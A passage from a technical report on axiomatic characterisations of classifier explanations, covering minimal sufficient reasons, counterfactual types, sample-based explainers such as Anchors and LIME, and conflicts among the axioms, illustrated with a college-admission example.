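Every sufficiency explainer also satisfies several other axioms, including Exhaustivity. If changing one feature takes an instance out of its class, any sufficient reason that fits the instance must mention that feature, because otherwise the reason would still fit after the change. The reasons can also replace the classifier, since for any applicant exactly one class has a reason that fits. This is a more demanding form of label recovery than the one in Wolf and colleagues' framework, because the decoder can only check whether literals match.

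Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Logic for Binary Classifiers and their Explanations*, justify requiring an explanation to guarantee the prediction with an idea from the philosophy of causation, that an explanation should identify something that remains stable when one intervenes elsewhere. In their example, a bank lends only to people who have a job and are either male or own property. Alice has a job, but she is a woman and rents a flat in the city centre. The sufficient reason for her rejection is that she is not male and owns no property, because the bank would still reject her if she changed her job or her address. This reason also shows that the bank's rule depends on her sex.

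### The minimal reasons for Admit and Deny

Explainers that satisfy sufficiency can differ greatly. One returns every set of literals that guarantees the class, which gives 19 reasons for Admit and 29 for Deny in the admission classifier. Another returns each instance as its own reason. Irreducibility leaves only the minimal reasons.

The table lists the eight applicants who passed the exam, with the minimal sufficient reasons that fit each of them.

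| F | W | G | Prediction | Minimal reasons that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Admit | {E = 1, F = 0} |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Admit | {E = 1, F = 0}, {E = 1, G = 1} |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Admit | {E = 1, F = 0}, {E = 1, W = 1} |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Admit | {E = 1, F = 0}, {E = 1, W = 1}, {E = 1, G = 1} |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Deny | {F = 1, W = 0, G = 0} |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Admit | {E = 1, G = 1} |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Admit | {E = 1, W = 1} |
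| 1 | 1 | 1 | Admit | {E = 1, W = 1}, {E = 1, G = 1} |

All eight applicants who failed the exam have the reason {E = 0}, and one of them also fits {F = 1, W = 0, G = 0}.

The applicant from the running example is in the second-to-last row. Their reason can also be found without the table, using a deletion procedure that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe. It starts with the whole instance and goes through the literals one at a time, dropping each one that isn't needed to guarantee the prediction. E = 1 stays, because the other literals also fit someone who failed the exam. F = 1 can go, because the other three literals still guarantee admission. W = 1 stays, because {E = 1, G = 0} fits the denied applicant in the fifth row. G = 0 can go, which leaves {E = 1, W = 1} as the reason. When several minimal reasons fit an instance, the order of deletion determines which one the procedure finds.

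Amgoud and Ben-Naim write the same classifier as five rules and remark that the minimal reasons correspond to the rules' preconditions. This is true only of the rule for E = 1 and F = 0 and the rule for E = 0. The second Admit rule has the precondition {E = 1, F = 1, W = 1}, where F = 1 is superfluous. The third has {E = 1, F = 1, W = 0, G = 1}, where both F = 1 and W = 0 are superfluous. In the other Deny rule, E = 1 is superfluous. A function that returned these preconditions would still be a sufficiency explainer, but it would violate Irreducibility and Relevance. It would also mislead our applicant by listing their first-time status as a reason for admission, when this status can only hurt their chances.

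The superfluous literals come from writing the classifier as a sequence of tests, in which later rules repeat the outcomes of earlier ones. Decision trees have the same structure, and people often consider them easy to interpret for that reason. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite experiments on trees built by state-of-the-art learning programs, where often more than 80% of the paths contained literals unnecessary for the prediction.

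### What the second characterisation establishes

The second characterisation theorem states that a function satisfies Feasibility, Representativity, Coherence and Irreducibility if and only if it returns all the minimal sufficient reasons for each class. The theorem is false as stated, because a function can satisfy the four axioms without returning all of these reasons. Every function that satisfies the axioms does return only minimal sufficient reasons, and the function that returns all of them satisfies the axioms.

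Suppose another college judges first-time applicants by their grades and everyone else by their work experience. It admits people with F = 1 and G = 1, or with F = 0 and W = 1. Admit then has three minimal sufficient reasons: {F = 1, G = 1}, {F = 0, W = 1} and {W = 1, G = 1}. The third is sufficient because someone with both experience and good grades gets in whichever criterion applies. A function that returns only the first two for Admit, and all the minimal reasons for Deny, satisfies the four axioms, since every admitted applicant fits one of the two. It also satisfies all nine compatible axioms, because every literal of the missing reason appears in one of the others. But a first-time applicant with experience and good grades would not learn from it that their first-time status made no difference.

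Logicians call such a selection a prime implicant cover, a set of minimal reasons that together account for every instance of the class. Darwiche and Hirth had already warned that covers can save computation but may give incomplete explanations. The four axioms characterise the family of functions that return a cover for each class. For the original admission classifier, the family has only one member, because each minimal reason fits some applicant whom no other minimal reason fits, so every cover must include it. For {E = 1, W = 1}, our applicant is the only such person.

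The theorem becomes true if Representativity is strengthened to require that every set of literals that guarantees the class contain a returned reason. The original axiom requires this only when the set is a whole instance. A minimal sufficient reason contains no smaller sufficient reason, so the function must return it. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, avoid the error in their theorem for functions that use only a sample of instances. In that theorem, Irreducibility restricts a function to minimal reasons without requiring it to return them all. They prove uniqueness only for functions that return every sufficient set, minimal or not, and they add an axiom forbidding omissions to do so.

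### Too many reasons, or reasons that are too long

There can be many minimal reasons, and each can be long. Suppose a committee of 21 people decides by majority, and each vote is a feature. Every set of 11 votes in favour is a minimal sufficient reason for approval, so there are 352,716 such reasons. The function cannot leave any out, because each is the only reason that fits when exactly those 11 people vote in favour. If all 21 people vote in favour, all 352,716 reasons fit that single decision.

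Minimal reasons can also be as long as the instance itself. If a classifier outputs Yes exactly when an even number of its features equal 1, changing any single feature reverses the output, so every minimal reason is a complete instance. For this classifier, a function that returns the whole input satisfies all nine compatible axioms. Irreducibility rules out returning the whole input only when some feature can be dropped and the rest still guarantee the prediction.

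Marques-Silva and Ignatiev advocate sufficient reasons for high-risk uses but list size among the open problems. The reason with the fewest literals is harder to compute, and in the experiments they cite, searching for it did not shorten explanations much. Other researchers accept reasons that guarantee the label only with high probability. For the admission classifier, {E = 1} would be such a reason, since it is right for seven of the eight applicants it fits. By the first characterisation, any such relaxation must give up one of the three axioms. Accepting {E = 1} would violate Coherence, because the eighth applicant also fits the reason {F = 1, W = 0, G = 0} for Deny.

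One can also change the form of the explanation. Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons. For Greg, who passed the exam, has applied before and has worked but has low grades, it is

E = 1 and (F = 0 or W = 1).

This single condition replaces two reasons. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) points out that the complete reason can be compact even when the number of sufficient reasons grows exponentially with the number of features. For the unanimous committee, it is the condition that at least 11 people voted in favour. But the complete reason is a formula rather than a set of literals, so it lies outside the explanation space that Amgoud and Ben-Naim chose for readability. For other classifiers, the formula could also be hard to read.

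Literals also work poorly for features with many values. If the college admitted everyone with an exam score of at least 60, a sufficient reason in literals would be "the score was 74", which does not show that 61 would have been enough. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes general sufficient reasons, which can allow a set of values for a feature. They are logically weaker than ordinary sufficient reasons, so they show more of what did not matter to the prediction.

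### When some instances are impossible

The other main objection is to the assumption that every combination of feature values can occur. Under this assumption, a sufficient reason must hold even for inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man or a student who takes an advanced course without its prerequisite. This can make reasons longer than necessary. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the reason "A and not B" covers the same patients as "A".

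Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, therefore treat the classifier as undefined on impossible instances. They call a set of literals sufficient if every possible instance that contains it has the predicted label. Since there are fewer instances to check, every ordinary sufficient reason contains one that is sufficient under the constraint, and the contained reason can be much shorter. For example, if having one feature implies having all the others, a reason that lists every feature shrinks to a single literal.

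In one example, a company shortlists graduates by the courses they took. For a student who took all four courses, there are two ordinary reasons for the prediction. One is that the student took Logic and Knowledge Representation, and the other is that the student took Knowledge Representation and Probability. When the university's enrolment rules are added as constraints, Knowledge Representation alone is sufficient.

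Existing tools can compute such reasons if one gives every impossible instance the label to be explained. Gorji and Rubin show that giving these instances the opposite label produces the longest reasons instead of the shortest.

Suppose that everyone who has applied to the college before has since found work, so that F = 0 implies W = 1. Four of the 16 instances are then impossible, and the reason {F = 1, W = 0, G = 0} for Deny shortens to {W = 0, G = 0}, since only first-time applicants can lack work experience. The shorter reason guarantees a denial only if the constraint holds. Without it, the classifier would admit a repeat applicant who has no work experience and low grades but has passed the exam.

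Shortening reasons does not remove all redundancy. Under the same constraint, {E = 1, F = 0} and {E = 1, W = 1} are both minimal reasons for admitting Greg, but the first is redundant because everyone it fits also has work experience and so fits the second. In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) construct a case with far more redundancy. The classifier reads only the last of n features, and that feature is 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are 1. With 21 features, all equal to 1, the prediction has 184,757 minimal reasons: the last feature on its own, and every set of ten of the other features.

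Cooper and Amgoud restate Success, Explainability, Irreducibility and Coherence for single predictions and possible instances. Coherence now forbids two reasons for different classes only if some possible instance fits both. For example, it still forbids giving "it milks its young" as the reason why a mouse is a mammal and "it lays eggs" as the reason why an eagle is not, because a platypus does both. Cooper and Amgoud also add three axioms.

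- Consistency, in yet another sense of the word: no reason violates a constraint.
- Independence: if one reason for a prediction fits every possible instance that another fits, and more besides, the function does not return both.
- Non-Equivalence: no two reasons for the same prediction fit exactly the same possible instances.

To satisfy these axioms, Cooper and Amgoud compare reasons by coverage, the set of possible instances that a reason fits. Their function discards every sufficient reason whose coverage is a proper subset of another's, keeps only minimal sets among the rest, and picks one from each group with equal coverage. Greg receives only {E = 1, W = 1}, and in the example with 21 features only the last feature remains. The function satisfies all seven axioms, though they do not prove that it is the only one that does. Its reasons are also harder to compute in the worst case.

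Excluding impossible instances also allows a minimal sufficient reason to mention a feature that the classifier ignores. This cannot happen when every combination of feature values is allowed, because a minimal sufficient reason then contains only relevant literals. Suppose a classifier predicts a hike whenever it is not raining, and rain always makes the road wet. On a day when the road is dry, "the road is dry" is a minimal sufficient reason for the prediction, even though the classifier does not use the state of the road. Coverage removes this reason, because "it is not raining" also fits days when something other than rain has made the road wet.

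If the road were wet only when it rained, however, the two reasons would have the same coverage. Non-Equivalence would then require the function to drop one of them, and Cooper and Amgoud's definition doesn't specify which. If another feature always matched a protected one, such as sex, the function could name that feature instead. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier uses the protected feature may therefore do better with the original definition, which includes impossible instances.

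## Axioms for explanations of what would change a prediction

In the running example, a sufficient reason for admitting the applicant is that they passed the exam and had worked. An applicant the college rejected is more likely to ask what would have changed the decision. Counterfactual explanations answer that question. They can cite something the applicant has, as in "if you had not passed the exam, the college would have rejected you", or something the applicant lacks, as in "if you had worked, the college would have admitted you".

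### Necessary reasons for a class

Amgoud and Ben-Naim cover only the first form, and only for whole classes. They call a set of literals necessary for a class if every instance of the class contains every literal in it. The necessary sets are therefore the sets of core literals, including the empty set. Three functions return such sets.

| Function | What it returns | Admit | Deny | Axioms it violates |
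|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-counterfactual | Every necessary set | ∅, {E = 1} | ∅ | Explainability, Exhaustivity, Coherence |
| Min-counterfactual | The minimal non-empty necessary sets | {E = 1} | No reason | Success, Representativity, Exhaustivity, Coherence |
| Max-counterfactual | The largest necessary set | {E = 1} | ∅ | Explainability, Exhaustivity, Coherence |

None of the three functions gives a denied applicant any information. Deny has no core literal, so the functions can return only the empty set or no explanation. The all- and max-counterfactual functions satisfy Representativity only because the empty set fits every applicant.

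All three satisfy Coreness, so they violate Exhaustivity and leave out W = 1. They also violate Coherence, because a necessary reason for a class does not guarantee that class. For the min-counterfactual function, a counterexample needs at least three classes. Suppose a classifier with two binary features assigns c₁ to (0, 0), c₃ to (1, 1), and c₂ to everything else. The literal f₁ = 0 is necessary for c₁ and f₂ = 1 is necessary for c₃, yet (0, 1) satisfies both literals.

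The omission of W = 1 matters for our applicant, who would not have been admitted without work experience. W = 1 is not necessary for the class, because other people are admitted without it. An explanation function therefore has to use the individual applicant's data to identify W = 1 as necessary for this applicant.

### Nine axioms for counterfactuals

Amgoud and Cooper put the instance x into the question and allow both forms of counterfactual. "Writing" a set of literals L into x means giving each feature in L its value from L and leaving the other features alone. Three of their nine axioms come from the 2022 system: Success, Coreness and Explainability, which they rename Non-Triviality. The other six are:

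- Equivalence: instances of the same class receive the same explanations.
- Feasibility: every explanation consists of literals of x. (In the 2022 system, a reason only had to fit some instance of the class.)
- Sceptical Validity: changing all the features in L, and no others, always changes the class, whatever the new values are.
- Novelty: no explanation contains a literal of x.
- Strong Validity: every instance that contains L has a different class from x.
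- Weak Validity: writing L into x changes the class.

Coreness implies Feasibility, Strong Validity implies Weak Validity, and each of the three validity axioms implies Non-Triviality. Sceptical Validity restricts only explanations made up of x's own literals. If L contains a value that x does not have, no instance differs from x by losing exactly L, so the axiom holds vacuously. For example, {G = 1} satisfies Sceptical Validity even though better grades would not have changed our applicant's result.

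### Seven conflicts

Amgoud and Cooper prove that Success is incompatible with each of these combinations:

- Non-Triviality and Coreness
- Feasibility and Sceptical Validity
- Novelty and Strong Validity
- Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Novelty
- Feasibility and Weak Validity
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility
- Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Novelty

Two of these conflicts follow directly from the definitions. Feasibility rules out Weak Validity because writing an applicant's own literals into their application changes nothing. The other conflict arises because a non-empty set cannot consist entirely of the applicant's literals and also contain none of them.

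The conflict with Non-Triviality and Coreness carries over from the 2022 system, where it arises because a class such as Deny may have no core literal. Two denied applicants who share no literal are enough to prove three more conflicts. Ann passed the exam but is applying for the first time and has neither work experience nor good grades. Ben failed the exam but has applied before and has both work experience and good grades.

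1. Equivalence requires the same explanations for both. With Feasibility, these could contain only literals that Ann and Ben share. That leaves the empty set, which Non-Triviality forbids.
2. With Novelty, they could contain only literals that neither has. Each feature has two values, and Ann and Ben have one each, so nothing remains.
3. Novelty requires Ann's explanation to consist of literals she lacks. Ben has all of those, so the explanation fits him too. Since the classifier denies Ben, the explanation does not guarantee a different class, and Strong Validity fails.

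The conflict between Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity arises only when some feature has at least three values. If all features are binary, an explainer can take any instance y of another class and return the literals of x that y lacks. Each of those features has only one other value, so changing them all turns x into y, which has a different class.

If a combination of axioms, together with the axioms it implies, avoids these conflicts, then some function satisfies it, but that function may be trivial. Success, Equivalence, Feasibility, Coreness and Novelty, for example, are compatible only because a function may return the empty set for every question. Amgoud and Cooper's proof leaves three options for a function that gives a non-empty explanation for every question. It can return x's own literals, and then it satisfies none of the other six axioms. It can return new literals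 that satisfy Weak Validity, which rules out Equivalence and Strong Validity. Or it can satisfy Equivalence and Strong Validity and give up Feasibility and Novelty.

### Five types of counterfactual

Amgoud and Cooper illustrate their types with a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
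| Hot | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| Mild | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| Freezing | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

The next table gives the axioms that characterise each type. Its last two columns list the minimal reasons (those with no unnecessary literal) for the admitted applicant and for a freezing day with a friend who likes reading.

| Type | Axioms | Admitted applicant | Freezing, reading (Cinema) |
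|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, Non-Triviality | {E = 1} | None |
| Sceptical necessary | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | {E = 1}, {W = 1} | None |
| Global sufficient | Strong Validity | {E = 0}, {F = 1, W = 0, G = 0} | {hot}, {mild, climbing}, {freezing, skiing} |
| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty, Strong Validity | {E = 0} | {hot}, {mild, climbing} |
| Credulous sufficient | Novelty, Weak Validity | {E = 0}, {W = 0} | {hot}, {skiing}, {mild, climbing} |

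Necessary reasons consist of values that change the class when the instance loses them, and sufficient reasons against the predicted class consist of values that change it when the instance gains them. With only two classes, a global sufficient reason against Admit is a sufficient reason for Deny, as defined in the previous section.

Global reasons hold for the whole class, while the other three types depend on the instance. Our applicant has two single-feature necessary reasons, the exam and the work experience, and only the exam is also a global reason.

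A sceptical reason must lead to a different prediction in every case it covers, whereas a credulous one must do so in at least one. On the freezing day, replacing reading with skiing changes the decision from Cinema to Mountain, so {skiing} is a credulous sufficient reason. It is not a sceptical one, because the classifier also chooses the cinema for a skier on a mild day. Similarly, {W = 0} is a credulous but not a sceptical reason for our applicant, who would not have been admitted without work experience, because the college admits other people who have never worked.

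The freezing day has no necessary reason of either kind. Changing only the temperature could lead to a mild day, changing only the activity could lead to climbing, and changing both could lead to a mild day with a skier. The classifier still predicts Cinema in all three cases. This example shows the remaining conflict, which is between Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity.

The union of two necessary reasons is also not always a necessary reason. On a mild day with a climber, {mild} and {climbing} are both sceptical necessary reasons for Mountain. Their union {mild, climbing} is not, because changing both features could give a freezing day with a skier, for which the classifier still chooses Mountain.

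Under each characterisation theorem, a function satisfies the listed axioms exactly when it returns only reasons of that type, though it may omit some or all of them. For credulous sufficient reasons, Amgoud and Cooper add a theorem that includes Success. A function satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity exactly when it ranks all partial assignments, with credulous sufficient reasons above all the others, and returns the highest-ranked ones.

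### Where existing methods fall

By this classification, nearly all published counterfactual methods return credulous sufficient reasons. They find the closest instance with a different class and report what is new in it, but they define "closest" differently. Some minimise the set of features that change, some the number of those features, and others a numerical distance. Amgoud and Cooper give the ranking that corresponds to each. Their definition for distances needs a small repair, because it also admits explanations that violate Novelty by including literals that x already has.

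They classify the min- and max-counterfactual functions from 2022 as global necessary explainers. Strictly, only the min-counterfactual function qualifies, because the max-counterfactual function returns the empty set for Deny.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines a related notion, the contrastive reason, as a set of features that can be changed to alter the prediction, though not every new value has to alter it. For the freezing day, the temperature alone is a contrastive reason, because a hot day would change the decision even though a mild one would not. Amgoud and Cooper dismiss such reasons as useless to people when features have more than two values. That seems too harsh, since someone who learns which feature to change has fewer changes to try.

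Contrastive reasons are also tied to sufficient reasons, which guarantee a prediction. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) recall in *Why this and not that?* that each minimal contrastive reason is a minimal set of features that overlaps every minimal sufficient reason, and vice versa. Greg, the repeat applicant with work experience and low grades, has the sufficient reasons {E = 1, F = 0} and {E = 1, W = 1}. Undoing both requires changing either the exam result E or both F and W, so his minimal contrastive reasons are {E} and {F, W}. Amgoud and Ben-Naim left contrastive explanations out of their 2022 system because of this duality.

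Geibinger and colleagues want an explanation to answer "why this?" and "why not that?" together. For a single instance, their explanation consists of a shared context, a condition that together with the context guarantees the actual class, and a second condition that together with the context guarantees the other class. Together, these parts must be as short as possible, with as much as possible in the context. For our applicant, the context is W = 1 and the contrast is E = 1 against E = 0. An applicant with work experience is admitted if they pass the exam and denied if they fail it.

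Amgoud and Cooper call the 2022 system the only notable earlier work on global counterfactuals. But *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2022) improved on AReS, an earlier method that summarises which changes would reverse unfavourable decisions across a whole population. *GLANCE* (2024) describes a later method of this kind with three goals: few recommended actions, low cost, and success for as many people as possible. These methods fit none of the five families because they allow an action to fail for some people, which Weak Validity forbids.

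### How hard it is to find one

Amgoud and Cooper analyse how hard it is to find a reason when the classifier is a logical formula over n binary features. For four of the five types, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every formula. A reason can be found with at most n calls to a SAT solver, a program that searches for inputs that make a formula true.

For credulous and global sufficient reasons, the hard part is finding any instance of another class. Given such an instance, the explanation is easy to produce. For example, if the college has the file of one admitted applicant, it can tell Ann every value in which that applicant differs from her.

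Sceptical sufficient reasons are the exception when features are binary, because one evaluation of the classifier is enough to find one or show that none exists. Exactly one instance contains all the literals that x lacks. If the classifier gives that instance a different class, those literals together form a sceptical sufficient reason. Otherwise, none exists, as with Ann. However, the resulting explanation changes every feature. Our applicant would learn that they would have been denied if they had failed the exam, applied before, never worked and had good grades, although failing the exam is enough. With more than two values per feature, this problem is NP-hard too.

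Finding a closest counterfactual is also NP-hard in general, but the difficulty depends on the kind of model. Bassan and colleagues report that computing the smallest contrastive reason takes polynomial time for a decision tree but is NP-hard for a neural network. Their own results are about sets of features that change the prediction with at least a given probability when redrawn at random. For a single prediction, finding a minimal set of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees. If the probability is averaged over a fixed dataset, the problem takes polynomial time for any model. Adding features to the set never lowers this average, so an algorithm can start with all the features and discard them one at a time.

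### Small, possible and affordable changes

Ann has seven credulous sufficient reasons, one for each non-empty selection from F = 0, W = 1 and G = 1. The axioms treat them all alike and don't require a change to be small, possible or easy to make. Ann could meet F = 0 by applying again next year, but W = 1 requires a job and G = 1 requires better grades. Minimising the number of changed features removes the four longer explanations but does not help her choose among the other three.

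Other researchers judge counterfactuals mainly by such properties. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) lists five standard requirements:

- validity, which here means reaching the desired class
- closeness to the original input
- sparsity, or few changed features
- plausibility, or agreement with the patterns in real data
- diversity among the alternatives offered

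An early method by Wachter and colleagues minimised a sum of two terms, one for closeness and one for reaching the desired prediction. DiCE later added diversity and sparsity, according to *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025). Many researchers also require actionability. In *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), users specify which features they are willing to change. A neural network trained to reconstruct realistic data also reconstructs the counterfactual, and a larger error indicates lower plausibility.

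Amgoud and Cooper regard these properties as a complement to their axioms, for choosing among reasons of the same type. They acknowledge that actionability can violate Success. For example, if a classifier uses only age, nobody can act on any explanation of its decisions. The properties also depend on things outside their framework, such as a distance, a dataset or a person's circumstances, so they are harder to state as axioms for every classifier.

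These properties also conflict in practice. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found none that was best on every measure. CADEX and Wachter's method produced close counterfactuals, but these could lie in regions where real data are rare. PPCEF and CCHVAE almost always reached the desired class and produced more plausible inputs, while DiCE and CEGP changed the fewest features. Among the global methods, AReS succeeded in only 17% of cases on a census dataset. Unlike the seven conflicts, which no method can avoid, these are measured trade-offs that a new method could improve on.

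*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) shows how little Weak Validity achieves without closeness. The researchers asked seven language models to classify people or houses from two to four features, and then to change the input so that their own answer would flip. They had collected each model's answer for every possible input, so they knew the smallest change that would work. OpenAI's o3 flipped its answer every time, but overshot the smallest change by 16% to 50% of the largest possible distance, depending on the dataset. When asked what would make it predict a price above $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models' average success rate at flipping their answer on the income data fell from 97% to 36%.

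Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found a more encouraging trend in ten open-weight models that edited film reviews and pairs of sentences. Each doubling of model size raised the share of successful edits by about 12 percentage points, and the edited texts stayed close to the originals. But the researchers could not compare these edits with the smallest ones that would have worked, because free text has too many possible inputs to list.

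## Axioms for explanations built from a sample of cases

A sufficient reason has to hold for every input, and 30 yes/no features allow more than a billion inputs. Most explanation methods therefore query the classifier on a sample, such as its training data or artificial variants of the instance. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) warns that with many features, such data cover a negligible fraction of the input space. An explanation fitted to them can miss interactions between features that appear only outside the sample.

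Suppose the college has the files of only two people. One is the applicant from the running example (E = 1, F = 1, W = 1, G = 0), whom the classifier admitted. The other is Dan (E = 0, F = 1, W = 0, G = 0), whom it denied. They differ only in the exam and work experience, so either feature is enough to distinguish them. On this sample, {E = 1} and {W = 1} both look like minimal sufficient reasons for Admit, and {E = 0} and {W = 0} for Deny.

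An applicant who failed the exam but has work experience fits both {W = 1} and {E = 0}. The classifier denies that applicant, so {W = 1} does not guarantee admission. {E = 1} and {W = 0} also conflict. Ann passed the exam and was denied, so {E = 1} does not guarantee admission. {W = 0} does not guarantee denial, because a repeat applicant who passed the exam gets in without work experience. Only {E = 0} holds for all 16 possible applicants.

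### Four axioms kept and six lost

Amgoud and Ben-Naim study functions of this kind that explain whole classes. Given a dataset with at least one instance of each class, such a function returns, for each class, every minimal set of literals that fits an instance of that class in the dataset and no instance of another class. According to their theorem, these functions satisfy Success, Explainability, Feasibility and Irreducibility, and violate the other six axioms. Representativity holds only in a weak form: every instance in the dataset has a reason that fits it.

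The theorem asserts the six violations for every choice of dataset, which is too strong. If the dataset contains all instances, the function returns the minimal sufficient reasons and violates only Coreness. With a smaller dataset, the losses depend on who is in it:

- The applicant and Dan are enough to break Coherence, Coreness (W = 1 is not core to Admit) and Exhaustivity (no reason mentions F or G).
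- If Ann replaces Dan, the only reasons are {W = 1} and {W = 0}, because she differs from the applicant only in work experience. Representativity now fails, since no reason for Admit fits an admitted person who has never worked. Completeness for core literals fails too, because E = 1 is missing.
- If the denied person had failed the exam and applied before, but otherwise matched the applicant, {F = 1} would count as a reason for Admit. This breaks Relevance, since first-time status can only hurt an applicant.

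Coherence holds when Ann is in the sample, because {W = 1} and {W = 0} contradict each other. But neither reason guarantees its class, because Coherence is not enough to guarantee this without full Representativity.

### Do Anchors and LIME violate Coherence?

Amgoud and Ben-Naim present their family of functions as an abstraction of Anchors and LIME, since both methods work from datasets that they generate in different ways. They add, without proof, that both methods violate Coherence.

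Unlike the abstraction, Anchors does not fix a dataset in advance. Its algorithm starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and draws fresh variants of the instance until it can identify the most precise candidate rules. It returns only the rule with the widest coverage among those it has found to be precise enough, whereas the abstraction returns all minimal reasons. A rule may also have exceptions even among the cases drawn, because Ribeiro and colleagues set the required precision at 0.95 in their experiments.

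The claim about Coherence still holds for Anchors, and the threshold is enough to prove it. Anchors can always return a rule that fits the instance, because the complete instance qualifies as one. So, as with sufficient reasons, a rule that has an exception conflicts with the rule that explains the exception.

If all 16 applicants are equally likely, no rule with an exception can reach a precision of 0.95, since one exception in 16 cases lowers it to 0.94. But for tabular data, Anchors takes its variants from real rows. If fewer than 5% of the rows describe first-time applicants with neither work experience nor good grades, {E = 1} is precise enough. If Anchors returned {E = 1} for our applicant, that rule would conflict with whatever rule explains Ann's denial.

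Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that anchors can conflict. They think this is unlikely, partly because anchors have high precision and partly because their procedure for choosing which anchors to show favours rules with little overlap. If anchors do conflict, they suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold. In the experiments in *ReasonX* (2026), however, a higher threshold made the rules longer and less general.

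There is also a theoretical reason not to treat a precision of 0.95 as almost 1. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that if the model can be a decision tree of any depth over continuous features, anchors with a precision below 1 are "fully uninformative", while perfectly precise ones are informative. Intuitively, a deep enough tree can behave in almost any way on the exceptions that a less precise anchor permits. If the tree's depth is limited, less precise anchors are informative too.

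Sarpong and Commey note that LIME and Anchors perturb the instance in closely related ways, but LIME returns weights, and the Coherence axiom concerns sets of literals. To apply the claim about Coherence to LIME, one would first have to convert the weights into reasons, for instance by taking the features with the largest positive weights, and the result could depend on the conversion. An example from Ribeiro and colleagues shows how conflicts could arise. LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", but the word does not have a positive influence in a review that says "not good".

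### Ten axioms that mention the sample

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui add the sample to the question, which now consists of the features and classes, the classifier, the sample (a dataset) and one instance x from it. Some of their axiom names clash with earlier ones, so the table gives this report's name for each axiom first.

| Axiom | Name in the paper | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Feasibility | Every explanation consists of literals of x |
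| Sample Validity | Validity | No explanation fits a sampled instance of another class |
| Success | Success | The function returns at least one explanation |
| Coherence | Coherence | Explanations of sampled instances from different classes never fit the same instance |
| Sample Irreducibility | Irreducibility | An explanation that lost any one literal would fit a sampled instance of another class |
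| Full-space Irreducibility | Strong Irreducibility | An explanation that lost any one literal would fit some possible instance of another class |
| Sample Completeness | Completeness | The function returns every set of x's literals that fits no sampled instance of another class |
| Full-space Completeness | Strong Completeness | The function returns every set of x's literals that fits no possible instance of another class |
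| Monotonicity | Monotonicity | Enlarging the sample never removes an explanation |
| Counter-Monotonicity | Counter-Monotonicity | Enlarging the sample never adds an explanation |

Despite their names in the paper, the two "strong" axioms are the weaker ones, since each follows from its sample version.

The defining axioms are Feasibility and Sample Validity. A function satisfies both if and only if it returns only weak abductive explanations, which are sets of x's literals that fit no sampled instance of another class. This characterisation theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. When our applicant is compared only with Dan, they have 12 weak abductive explanations, namely every subset of their literals that includes E = 1 or W = 1. Only the four that include both would remain valid if checked against all 16 applicants.

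Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui then determine which of the other axioms can be added. There are exactly five minimal conflicts:

- Feasibility, Success, Coherence and Sample Irreducibility
- Feasibility, Coherence and Sample Completeness
- Full-space Irreducibility and Full-space Completeness
- Feasibility, Sample Validity, Success, Sample Irreducibility and Monotonicity
- Feasibility, Sample Validity, Success, Sample Irreducibility and Counter-Monotonicity

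The sample with Dan is enough to prove the second conflict, because Sample Completeness requires the function to return both {W = 1} and {E = 0}. The third conflict arises because Full-space Completeness requires the function to return the whole instance, even when some of its literals are superfluous.

For the last two, we add Ann and Ben to the sample. Ben failed the exam but has applied before and has work experience and good grades. Ann refutes {E = 1} and Ben refutes {W = 1}, so the larger sample removes both of the applicant's minimal reasons. It also adds three new ones: {E = 1, W = 1}, {F = 1, W = 1} and {W = 1, G = 0}. The first is the true reason, while the third would imply that low grades helped the applicant get in.

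There are also five maximal compatible sets. All of them include Feasibility and Sample Validity, and each has a function that satisfies it.

| What the function returns | Other axioms satisfied |
|---|---|
| All weak abductive explanations | Success, both Completeness axioms, Counter-Monotonicity |
| The minimal weak abductive explanations | Success, both Irreducibility axioms |
| All reasons that are sufficient on the full space | Success, Coherence, Full-space Completeness, Monotonicity, Counter-Monotonicity |
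| The minimal reasons that are sufficient on the full space | Success, Coherence, Full-space Irreducibility, Monotonicity, Counter-Monotonicity |
| Nothing, for every question | Coherence, both Irreducibility axioms, Monotonicity, Counter-Monotonicity |

The third and fourth functions use the classifier's predictions on every possible input instead of the sample. No function that uses only the sampled labels can match them, because those labels leave open the possibility that every input outside the sample belongs to the class of x. Such a function can satisfy a full-space axiom for all classifiers only by satisfying the sample version, which brings back the conflict with Coherence.

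### Why short explanations cannot all agree

The first conflict matters most in practice, because it rules out giving everyone a short explanation without contradictions. The sample with Dan doesn't prove this conflict, since a function could return {E = 1} for the applicant and {E = 0} for Dan and satisfy all four axioms on that sample. A proof needs a sample on which no function can satisfy the conflicting axioms.

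The appendix to the 2024 paper uses three instances with two binary features.

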